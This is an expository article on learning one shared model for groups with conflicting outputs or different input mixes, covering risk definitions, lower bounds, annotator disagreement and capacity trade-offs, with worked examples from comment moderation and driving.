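# Learning One Model for Groups That Disagree About Outputs or Priorities

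## How a shared model is judged by the groups it serves

Many machine-learning systems use one trained model to serve several groups. A group here is a set of people or cases with its own mix of inputs and its own standard for which outputs are correct. Because the groups share the model, a change that helps one can hurt another, so anyone who trains it has to decide, on purpose or by default, how much weight to give each group's errors.

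Users of a website that filters out offensive comments may disagree about what is offensive. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed the removal judgements of 16,221 American respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women asked for removal with probability 0.33 and men with probability 0.30. The probability was 0.39 for Asian respondents and 0.35 for Black respondents, both higher than for White respondents. These gaps are modest, but they cannot come from one group having read nastier material, because the analysis compared people on the same comments. Differences in perceived toxicity do not fully explain the gaps either, since women and Asian respondents wanted more comments removed than their counterparts did but perceived no more toxicity. The collection deliberately over-represents comments that people argue about, so the figures are not rates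 for any real platform.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a public collection of posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. They also highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts where workers were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% of the pairs who chose different labels had at least half of their combined highlighted words in common. The disagreement looks more like a difference in standards than careless reading, though Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to rule out error.

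A driving system poses another kind of problem, because people in a snowy city and people in a desert city want the same things from a car but encounter very different amounts of ice and dust. Both groups want it to slow down on ice, keep its distance in blowing dust and not hit anyone. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a single system meant to handle all these conditions, including fog in San Francisco and snow in Denver. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that the company's public robotaxi service had reached 14 cities, including Denver, by September 2026.

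### Loss, risk and excess risk

Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, frame the general problem as $K$ prediction tasks that one model must handle together. One of their examples is a self-driving car in different locations and weather. The mathematics is the same if each task is replaced by a group.

There are $K$ groups, numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$. Group $k$ has an input distribution $p_k(x)$, which gives the frequency of each input $x$ in that group, and a conditional distribution $q_k(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability that $y$ is the correct output for $x$ by the group's own standards. Each input has a distribution over correct outputs rather than a single answer because members of a group differ among themselves and some outcomes are uncertain.

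An invented example illustrates the definitions, using two groups and two kinds of comments, crude jokes and political arguments. For both groups, 20% of comments are jokes and 80% are arguments. Group 1 judges that a joke should be removed 90% of the time, and group 2 does so 30% of the time. Both groups judge that an argument should be removed only 5% of the time.

The loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ is the cost of the model's output $f(x)$ when $y$ was correct. The simplest version costs 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so removing a comment that the reader wanted kept costs 1. Group risk is the average loss on a group's own inputs, judged by its own outputs:

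$$R_k(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_k}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_k(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big].$$

A filter that keeps everything has risk $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$ for group 1.

Write $R_k^*$ for the lowest risk that any predictor at all could reach for group $k$. For group 1 the best filter removes jokes and keeps arguments, and its risk is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.06$. The figure is not zero, since a tenth of the group's judgements favour keeping the jokes and no single decision can match both camps. For group 2 the best filter keeps everything, at a risk of 0.10. Excess risk is then the avoidable part:

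$$\mathcal{E}_k(f) = R_k(f) - R_k^*.$$

The keep-everything filter has an excess risk of $0.22 - 0.06 = 0.16$ for group 1 and of zero for group 2.

Raw risk can mislead when some groups are harder to predict than others. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) study groups of patients who have had different medical tests. They prove that one group's best achievable loss is no higher than another's if its records include all of the other group's tests and more, provided that both groups come from the same population and the model can ignore the extra tests. A high loss may therefore only mean that a group's records contain little information about the outcome, in which case focusing more on that group in training would not lower it.

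The last ingredient is the model class $\mathcal{F}$, the set of models the learner can choose from. Suppose the filter cannot tell jokes from arguments. Its class then contains only two models, one that keeps everything and one that removes everything, and the best it can do for group 1 is 0.22 instead of 0.06.

Researchers measure excess risk from different baselines. Wegel and colleagues subtract the lowest risk over all predictors. Konti and colleagues subtract the lowest risk within the model class, as does *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026). For the filter that cannot tell the two kinds of comment apart, keeping every comment gives group 1 an excess risk of 0.16 under the first convention and zero under the second. The scale can also differ. The main quantity in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* averages a group's loss over the whole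 population, so a bound of 0.01 still allows an excess of 0.20 among the members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. The lowest risk is unknown in practice under either convention, so Konti and colleagues have to estimate it by training and testing separate models on each group's data alone.

### Different outputs, different inputs, or both

By the definition of conditional probability, the joint distribution of a group's inputs and correct outputs factors into the two parts already named:

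$$P_k(x, y) = p_k(x)\, q_k(y \mid x).$$

Two groups can differ only in the outputs they want, the mix of inputs they encounter, or both. They have a priority difference when they agree on the right output for every input but encounter the inputs in different proportions. They have an output conflict when they want incompatible outputs for the same input.

Statisticians have older names for the underlying changes. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outputs given the inputs stays the same. In concept shift, the second distribution changes and the first stays the same. Their definitions compare one population before and after a model is deployed, but they apply equally well to two groups at the same time.

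Output conflict does not match concept shift exactly, because two groups can have different $q_k$ without conflicting. If 90% of one group and 70% of another want a joke removed, a filter that must either keep or remove it serves both best by removing it. If the model must output a probability of offence and the loss is the squared error, the best output is 0.9 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, so the groups do conflict. Whether a difference of opinion creates an output conflict therefore depends on the loss and on what the model is allowed to output.

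In the driving case, a single policy can have very different risks for two groups even when they agree on how the car should drive. Suppose a car makes an error on 4% of icy trips, 1% of dusty trips and no others. In the snowy city, 30% of trips are icy and 5% are dusty, so the risk is 1.25%. In the desert city, 1% are icy and 30% are dusty, so the risk is 0.34%. Halving the errors on ice would lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the snowy city and 0.02 in the desert city. Both groups would benefit, but the snowy city would gain thirty times as much. A perfect driver would satisfy both groups, so a trade-off appears only when the model's capacity is limited. With an output conflict, by contrast, no model that gives everyone the same output can achieve the lowest possible risk for both groups.

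Data cannot always show whether two groups "agree on every input". *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of how far two sets of outputs differ is ill-defined where the input distributions do not overlap. If the desert group never meets black ice, its data contain nothing about how it wants a car to behave there, so the claim that it would agree with the snowy city is an assumption about people. The assumption seems safe for driving but much less safe for comments that only one community ever encounters.

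In *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) judge that most shifts in real settings are compound, with more than one part of the distribution changing at once. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in average loss into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the outputs, and the same calculation applies to the difference in average loss between two groups.

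We can add a group 3 to the invented example, with group 2's opinions but with jokes making up half of the comments it meets. The keep-everything filter has a risk of 0.175 for group 3 and 0.22 for group 1, so the two groups look much alike. Giving group 1 the inputs of group 3 raises its risk from 0.22 to 0.475, and then replacing its opinions with those of group 3 lowers the risk to 0.175. The small difference of −0.045 is therefore the sum of an input effect of +0.255 and an output effect of −0.30. If the opinions are changed first, the output effect is −0.12 and the input effect is +0.075. The total is the same in either order, but the size of each effect depends on the order, so the attribution is partly a convention.

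### Comparing models on several risks at once

When a model serves several groups, its performance is a list of risks, one for each group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) calls this list a risk vector. One vector dominates another if it is no higher for any group and strictly lower for at least one. A model is Pareto optimal in its class if no other model in the class dominates it, so any model in the class that lowers one group's risk raises another's.

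Suppose the website has only three filters to choose from. The first keeps everything, and the second removes the jokes. The third uses a crude word list that removes all the jokes and also one argument in eight, more or less at random.

| Filter | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Excess risk, group 1 | Excess risk, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Remove jokes | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.08 |
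| Word list | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Removing jokes works better than the word list for both groups, so the word list is not Pareto optimal. The other two filters are Pareto optimal, because switching from either one to the other helps one group and hurts the other. The excess-risk columns lead to the same conclusion, and Wegel and colleagues note that they always must, because each group's excess risk differs from its risk only by a constant.

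Pareto optimality is a weak standard. It depends on which models are in the class. If the joke-removing filter is taken out, the word list becomes Pareto optimal without improving, because group 1 prefers it to keeping everything. A Pareto optimal model can also serve one group extremely poorly, as long as every available alternative that helps that group would make another group worse off. Choosing between the two Pareto optimal filters requires a further rule, such as a scalarization, which turns the list of risks into one number to minimize.

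### The weights in pooled training

Ordinary training contains such a rule already. Suppose a developer puts everyone's data into one pool and minimizes the average loss. If group $k$ supplies a share $s_k$ of the pool, then, as Konti and colleagues write it out, the average is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k R_k(f).$$

Each group's risk counts in proportion to its share of the data. If group 1 supplies 20% of the judgements and group 2 the rest, keeping everything has a weighted risk of $0.2 \times 0.22 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.124$ and removing jokes has one of 0.156, so training favours keeping everything. With equal shares the risks are 0.16 and 0.12, so training favours removing jokes. The result changes when group 1's share passes one third. It can therefore depend on who happened to sign up as a labeller, even if nobody chose it.

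Replacing risk with excess risk does not change the result because, as Konti and colleagues observe, it only subtracts the constant $\sum_k s_k R_k^*$ from every model's score. With group 1 at 20%, the two filters score 0.032 and 0.064, as far apart as before. Excess risk shows which groups bear an avoidable loss, but using it does not by itself change how pooled training treats them.

A group's influence depends on how often it meets an input as well as on its share $s_k$. Its weight in the pooled data at input $x$ is proportional to $s_k\, p_k(x)$. When groups 1 and 2 are pooled equally, 60% of the judgements on jokes are for removal. When groups 1 and 3 are pooled equally, only 47% are, although group 3 holds the same opinions as group 2, because group 3 sees more jokes and so supplies more of the judgements on them. A flexible model would therefore remove jokes if trained on the first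 pool but keep them if trained on the second. Wegel and colleagues consider this dependence on $p_k$ useful because, if it is known which group is likelier to meet an input, a model can give priority to that group's risk there and so reach better trade-offs.

In driving, the weighting can leave a rare condition with little influence on the average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, stress that a training objective specifies a distribution of data as well as a loss. In their example, a car learns to imitate human drivers, and a model that predicts routine driving on wide roads slightly better can have the lower average loss even if it handles rare hazards far worse. The same can happen to a small group. If 1% of the pooled data come from the snowy city, a change that lowers the desert city's risk by 0.1 percentage points and raises the snowy city's by 4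 still improves the average. Waymo reported that its current system drew on over 100 million fully autonomous miles, and tens of thousands of miles in snow. If these data were pooled without reweighting, the snow miles would carry less than a thousandth of the weight, though Waymo also uses simulation and closed courses to train for such conditions.

Chen and Lee measured how the composition of a moderator pool affects how much each group benefits from comment removal. They simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from their respondents and let one randomly chosen team member who had rated a comment decide whether to remove it. They then calculated how much the removals reduced the toxicity that each group perceives. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. The pattern held when several moderators voted on each comment. Even when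 the pool matched the general American population, Black respondents got the smallest reduction of the four racial groups. The simulation trains no model, but its decisions come from the same kind of pooled human judgement that trained filters learn from.

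## When groups want different outputs for the same input

When groups want different outputs for the same input, pooled training favors the group with more data. No other method of training a shared model can entirely remove the loss this conflict causes. The size of the unavoidable loss depends on how often both groups encounter the disputed inputs.

### The least error a shared model can make

Suppose first that each group wants one output for every input, $f_1(x)$ for group 1 and $f_2(x)$ for group 2, and that any other output is an error for that group. Let $D$ be the set of inputs on which $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ. The model receives $x$ but not the user's group. Its output may be random, so let $a(x)$ be the probability that it outputs $f_1(x)$ and $b(x)$ the probability that it outputs $f_2(x)$. On $D$ these are different outputs, so $a(x) + b(x) \le 1$.

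An input $x$ in $D$ adds $p_1(x)(1-a(x))$ to group 1's risk and $p_2(x)(1-b(x))$ to group 2's. The two failure probabilities add up to at least 1, and neither density is below the smaller of the two, so the total is at least $\min(p_1(x), p_2(x))$. Adding up over $D$ gives

$$R_1 + R_2 \;\ge\; \int_D \min\big(p_1(x), p_2(x)\big)\,dx.$$

The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the worse-off group's risk is at least half of this integral.

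Suppose two groups disagree about which of two possible outputs to give for each of three kinds of input, A, B and C.

| Input kind | Share of group 1's inputs | Share of group 2's inputs | Smaller share | Chance that the model gives group 1's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The smaller shares add up to 0.5, so the two risks sum to at least 0.5 and the larger risk is at least 0.25. The policy in the last column achieves both minimums. Group 1 loses half of B and all of C, for a risk of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, and group 2 loses half of B and all of A, for the same risk. Giving B entirely to group 1 would keep the sum at 0.5, but group 1's risk would be 0.1 and group 2's would be 0.4.

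If both groups met the three kinds of input in identical proportions, the sum would be 1, and the model could give the worse-off group the output it wants at most half the time. If the groups had no kind of input in common, the limit would be zero, because the model could always give each group the output it wants.

The worse-off group's risk can't always be brought down to the lower bound of half the integral. Suppose the groups disagree about only one kind of input, which makes up 20% of group 1's inputs and 80% of group 2's. The bound is then 0.1. If the model always gives group 2's output for that input, group 1 has a risk of 0.2 and group 2 has a risk of 0. To equalize the risks, the model has to give group 2's output four times in five, which leaves each group with a risk of 0.16. This lowers the worse-off group's risk by 0.04 but raises the sum of the two risks by 0.12, from 0.2 to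 0.32.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, derive the exact value for two groups and two outputs. When each group wants one definite output, their formula reduces to

$$\max_{0 \le \omega \le 1} \int_D \min\big(\omega\, p_1(x),\ (1-\omega)\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx.$$

Setting $\omega = 1/2$ gives half the integral, which is correct for the three-kind example. For the lopsided example, $\omega = 0.8$ and the formula gives 0.16. Wang and colleagues place no restriction on the model and assume that the distributions are known, so neither more data nor a larger model class can get below this value. Getting below it requires information about the user's group or a richer description of the input.

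Real groups are seldom unanimous. For a filter that must keep or remove each comment, let $\eta_k(x)$ be the share of group $k$'s judgements in favour of removal. The wrong decision gives the group an expected loss $|2\eta_k(x) - 1|$ higher than the right one. The same argument gives a lower bound on the sum of the excess risks if we multiply $p_k(x)$ by this margin. In the earlier example, jokes make up 20% of both groups' comments, and 90% of group 1's judgements but only 30% of group 2's favour removing them. The two products are $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, so the excess risks sum to at least 0.08, which is exactly group 2's excess risk when the filter removes every joke. Removing two jokes in three at random would give each group an excess risk of about 0.053.

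The best single output depends on how strongly each group leans, as well as which way. Wegel and colleagues illustrate this with two biased coins, one that usually lands heads and one that usually lands tails. The best guess for each coin alone is the side it usually lands on, but the best single guess for both depends on which bias is stronger. If only 60% of group 1's judgements favoured removal, group 1 would still prefer to remove the jokes, but keeping them would now give the lower total.

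### When an average is an acceptable compromise

Some outputs lie on a scale, such as an estimated probability that a comment offends. With squared loss there is then a middle way. Let $f_k(x)$ be the average output that group $k$ wants at $x$, and let $w_k$ be the weight on group $k$'s risk. Apart from a constant that the model cannot affect, the weighted loss at input $x$ is

$$\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)\,\big(g(x) - f_k(x)\big)^2.$$

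Setting the derivative with respect to $g(x)$ to zero gives

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)\, f_k(x)}{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)}.$$

The best compromise is a weighted average of the outputs the groups want, in which each group gets more weight on the inputs it meets more often. Wegel and colleagues obtain the same formula for a wider family called Bregman losses, which includes the logistic loss common in classification. The formula requires that the groups share one loss and that the model class is unrestricted. A limited class may not contain a model that matches this average at every input.

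In the three-kind example with equal weights, $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$, the model outputs $0.6/0.7 = 0.857$ on A, 0.5 on B and 0.143 on C. Each group's average squared error is about 0.161, compared with 0.25 for a model that outputs 0.5 everywhere. Wang and colleagues' version of the limit for squared loss implies that no group-blind model can bring the worse-off group's error below about 0.161.

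Averaging the groups' outputs works for some tasks but not others. If one group would rate a comment 0.9 for offensiveness and another 0.7, a rating of 0.8 is nearly right for both. But if a car learns from two groups of drivers, one that passes an obstacle on the left and another that passes it on the right, the average steering angle points at the obstacle. That angle still minimizes squared loss, so squared loss is the wrong objective for a choice between separate options.

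On kind A, the average output of 0.857 gives group 1 a squared error of 0.02 and group 2 one of 0.73. A lottery that outputs 1 with probability 0.857 and 0 otherwise gives them expected squared errors of 0.14 and 0.86. If squared error accurately measures the harm, both groups should prefer the average. If only an exact match is useful to them, the lottery is better, because the average never matches what either group wants. So the average is a reasonable compromise when a group gets some benefit from an output that is only part of the way to what it wants.

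### Differing labels without conflict

The limits above concern what groups want, but developers usually observe only labels, which can differ between people who want the same thing. One reason is carelessness. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators respond inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If two people with identical standards each change their answer to a yes-or-no question a quarter of the time when asked again, and their slips are independent, they will also disagree with each other a quarter of the time.

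When there are two possible labels and the slip rate is below one half, random slips pull a group's average towards 50% but cannot move it past 50%. If 90% of one group and 60% of another vote to remove a comment, the second group may simply be less careful. If the figures are 90% and 30%, and enough people voted for them to be reliable, random slips alone cannot explain the difference.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) follows earlier work in reserving the term "annotation error" for labels given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or misread instructions. Individual labels are hard to sort this way because datasets rarely record people's reasons. The main sources of error also depend on the standard that labels are compared with. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), ambiguity in the items is a leading source of error when the standard is a shared consensus label,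 but when the standard is each annotator's own self-evaluation, the differences mainly reflect stable tendencies of the annotators, which more data would not remove.

A second cause is a feature missing from the input. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where a reader has to know who wrote the text to judge whether it is hate speech. Suppose that two groups both want such a comment removed exactly when an outsider wrote it. Community members write 90% of these comments in the first group's feeds and 20% in the second's, so the first group wants to keep most of them and the second wants to remove most of them. For a filter that receives only the text, this amounts to an output conflict, and the lower bound applies in full. Adding the author to the input leaves only a priority difference.

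Missing context also affects labels that have little to do with values. In the data behind *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), crowdworkers named the logical relation between two passages but saw only a sentence or two of surrounding text. Some disagreed because they imagined the rest of the novel differently. Of the causes of disagreement the study counted, 31% were inherent ambiguity and 11% were annotation error.

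The request may also be incomplete. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", an annotator can tag Berlin as a place or as an organization, and both tags are right until the guidelines specify one. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier studies, calls this ambiguity and recommends better instructions. It recommends the same for subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs. The two cases seem different to us as users of the labels, because a rule about which jokes are offensive makes the labels agree by adopting one side's standard, while a rule about city names disadvantages nobody.

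Developers can also remove disagreement through their choice of annotators. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected judgements of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. Their first pilot accepted anyone living in the target country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required annotators to be nationals of the country who were born there and still lived there. This makes sense for a study of how each community judges its own dialect, but it also excludes disagreement from residents who were born elsewhere or hold another nationality.

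### Several acceptable outputs

Two groups may produce different outputs and still have no quarrel, because each would have been content with the other's. Let $S_k(x)$ be the set of outputs that group $k$ accepts at $x$. The groups conflict at $x$ only if no output belongs to all of these sets, that is, if

$$\bigcap_k S_k(x) = \varnothing.$$

If one group accepts a formal or neutral tone in a letter and another accepts a neutral or casual one, a neutral letter satisfies both. The region $D$ in the lower bound should therefore contain only inputs for which the groups have no acceptable output in common.

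Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study learning under this definition of correctness. Their setting has a single set of correct answers per input, as in proving a theorem, where any valid proof will do, but their results on sets also apply to groups. One result implies that checking groups in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one group accepts a formal or neutral tone, another accepts formal or casual, and a third accepts neutral or casual. Every pair of groups shares an acceptable tone, but no tone suits all three. If the three groups have the same inputs, their risks sum to at least 1, so the worst-off group's risk is at least one third.

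If each group accepts at most $m$ outputs and no output suits every group, then some set of at most $m+1$ groups already has no output in common. The proof starts with any one group and adds, for each output it accepts, a group that rejects that output. For example, if a hundred groups each accept at most two tones and no tone suits all of them, then some three or fewer of those groups have no tone in common.

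Ordinary training data can omit the outputs that both groups accept. Suppose one group accepts formal and neutral letters but always writes formal ones, and another accepts neutral and casual letters but always writes casual ones. The pooled data contain no neutral letters, so a model that imitates both groups equally often fails each group half the time, although both would accept neutral letters. Hanneke and colleagues call a single correct output for an input a demonstration, and prove that demonstrations can be far less informative than complete sets of correct outputs. With at most $m$ correct outputs per input, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^m$ demonstrations, even for problems that need only about $1/\varepsilon$ examples with complete sets. For two correct outputs and a 1% error rate, that is roughly 10,000 demonstrations compared with 100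 complete sets, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Telling a model whether its own output was acceptable can considerably reduce its mistakes. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026), a learner answers $T$ queries in turn, and its excess is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule in a given class. A rule is counted as wrong on a query unless it gives exactly the set of acceptable answers. If the learner sees one correct answer after each query, the excess can grow in proportion to $T$, even with only three candidate rules. If it also learns whether its own answer was acceptable, the excess grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. If it sees the full set of acceptable answers, the excess stays constant for some classes.

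A developer who suspects a conflict therefore has reason to ask each group which outputs it would accept, as well as what it would write. The answers will depend on what people count as acceptable. Someone may tolerate a neutral letter but still much prefer a formal one. The groups' sets of acceptable outputs then overlap, but a milder trade-off remains.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed count of disagreements over language-model responses. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets in which people judged pairs of responses to the same prompt. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing the better response or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response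 from 1 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues called a pair of responses "diverging" if annotators preferred different ones, unless every annotator's preference was slight or a tie. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. The researchers listed ten causes of disagreement after studying 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently classified 50 new pairs from each, with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

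| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
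| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or degenerate text in a response | 14% | 24% |

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites these results as attributing fewer than 25% of the disagreements to pure annotation error. The last row measures such error only loosely, because it covers flawed responses whose faults some annotators missed or forgave. The list has no row for accidental clicks, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement is random.

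The figures also don't measure how often the annotators' acceptable sets fail to overlap. In one MultiPref example, the choice is between a response of 356 words and one of 53. The annotations record only which is better, and both readers might be happy with 150 words. A prompt with several readings may need only a clarifying question or an answer that covers each reading. Disputes over whether to comply at all look more like true output conflicts, and they account for only about 5% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, or 2% of all its pairs. That estimate is very rough because the samples are so small, and some of the safety disputes are probably true output conflicts too.

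Individuals can also disagree often without their groups being in conflict. If two groups both split 70 to 30 the same way on a comment, two people drawn at random disagree 42% of the time, but the groups don't differ. Xu and Jurgens find that demographic traits help explain labels in socially charged tasks such as hate speech, but not consistently in tasks such as judging word similarity. They also cite work in which people's moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. A developer who divides users by country may therefore fail to separate the people who disagree.

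### What a majority vote discards

Most datasets keep one label per item, usually the majority's. Majority voting removes some random error, but it also discards the margin of the vote, which determines the best compromise. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that a comment two of three annotators call sexist then looks the same as one all three do, and that a model that sides with the third annotator is counted as wrong.

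Majority labels can be less consistent than the people who supplied them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second do not, so only one sentence is labelled hate speech, even though no annotator changed their mind. To test the effect, the paper compares two models on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 social-media posts with at least three labels each from a pool of 18 annotators. The baseline learned the majority label directly, while the alternative learned to predict each annotator's label and then took the majority vote. The alternative matched the true majority better, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 59.5 against 57.3. Its advantage was less clear for emotion labels,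 where it did better on only two of six emotions in the full dataset and some annotators had supplied very few examples.

Keeping every annotator's vote in the training data does not by itself teach a model which cases are contested. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which score responses so that a language model can learn to produce better ones. When trained on majority labels from MultiPref, the reward model gave the response it preferred an average 0.79 probability of being better on pairs where annotators agreed, and 0.80 on pairs where they diverged. Training on all the individual votes lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.66, which are just as close together. A model trained instead to predict a spread of scores for each response was somewhat better than chance at identifying the diverging pairs.

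Bazaid and Zubiaga obtained a similar result from 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, with three native speakers judging every comment in their dialect. They compared majority labels with "soft" labels, which record a two-to-one vote that a comment is sexist as two-thirds sexist. Soft labels brought their fine-tuned models closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models still could not reliably identify which comments were contested.

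## When groups agree on outputs but meet different inputs

Groups that differ only in their priorities could in principle share one model without any group getting worse outputs. They still compete in practice, either because the model is too small to be right everywhere or because the training data contain too few of the inputs that one group meets. A larger model can solve the first problem, and more data can solve the second.

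### Why the weights cancel

If every group wants the same output $f(x)$, the weighted average that is the best compromise under squared loss becomes

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)\, f(x)}{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)} = f(x).$$

The weights and the input distributions cancel. The same holds for other losses. If $f(x)$ is the best output for every group at every input, then $f$ gives each group its lowest possible risk. Every group's excess risk is therefore zero, even if their raw risks differ, and $f$ also minimizes any weighted sum of the risks and the largest risk. A poor choice of weights does no harm as long as, for each input, at least one group that meets it has positive weight.

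This argument assumes that the model class is well specified, meaning that it contains $f$. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes it as a known result that ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the training data most probable, then leads to the optimal model without reweighting the inputs. If the class does not contain $f$, the model that fits the training inputs best can differ greatly from the one that a group with other inputs needs.

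*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a version for finite data. For a large set of well-specified problems, the excess loss on a new mix of inputs is proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ training examples, times a factor that compares how informative the two mixes are about the model's parameters. Suppose the output is an unknown slope times the input, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the model has to learn the slope. If the squared inputs average 1 in the training data and 9 in one group, that group's excess squared error is about $9\sigma^2/n$, nine times the excess error on the training inputs. Both excess errors approach zero as $n$ grows. Reweighting the data towards the group would make learning less efficient in this setting, though it helps when no model in the class is correct.

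The assumption that the model class contains the true function is a strong one. For example, a straight line fitted to data from desert driving extends correctly to icy roads only if the true relationship is linear.

### A model too small for every input

The three kinds of input from the previous section, A, B and C, also illustrate limited capacity. Here the groups agree on the right output for every kind, but the model only has the capacity to get two kinds right. Each group's error is then the share of its inputs that belong to the remaining kind.

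| Kind the model gets wrong | Group 1's error | Group 2's error | Average, equal weights | Average, 80/20 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

All three options are Pareto optimal. With equal weights, the model drops B, as it would under a worst-group objective. If group 1 makes up 80% of the population and the weights match population shares, the model drops C, and the minority has an error of 0.6.

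The change between these outcomes is abrupt. With a weight of $s$ on group 1, dropping C gives an average error of $0.6 - 0.5s$, which is lower than B's 0.3 once $s$ exceeds 0.6. Raising group 1's weight from 59% to 61% therefore doubles group 2's error from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers group 1's from 0.3 to 0.1.

When the groups disagreed about all three kinds, their errors summed to at least 0.5 for any model that was not given the user's group. Here the groups agree on outputs, and a model with room for one more kind would bring both errors to zero. Without that room, changing the weights only changes how the errors are divided between the groups.

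Language models can show the same abrupt change. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. Models with 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the training data, but 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped when the share of biographies was low. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost none of the facts after training on each biography about 3,000 times at a 20% share.

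Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack of fixed size. A model that minimizes average loss uses its capacity where it lowers that loss most. In the table, the 80/20 weights give A, B and C total weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so C is the least valuable to store. A larger model starts learning the biographies at a smaller share of the data. Removing some biographies at random also helped, since each remaining fact could then appear more often. For a small group with a fixed share of the training data, it may therefore be more achievable to cover a few inputs well than to cover all of them thinly.

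### Noise, bias and variance by group

A group may have a high error because the model lacks capacity or because the training set has too few examples of the group's inputs. Suppose the snowy city supplies 1% of the trips in a training set, and 2% of its trips involve black ice. A set of 10,000 trips then contains two black-ice trips on average, and about one such set in seven contains none. If there are none, even a model large enough to handle black ice has to guess, and reweighting cannot supply the missing trips.

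Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these causes by splitting a group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_k = \text{noise}_k + \text{bias}_k + \text{variance}_k.$$

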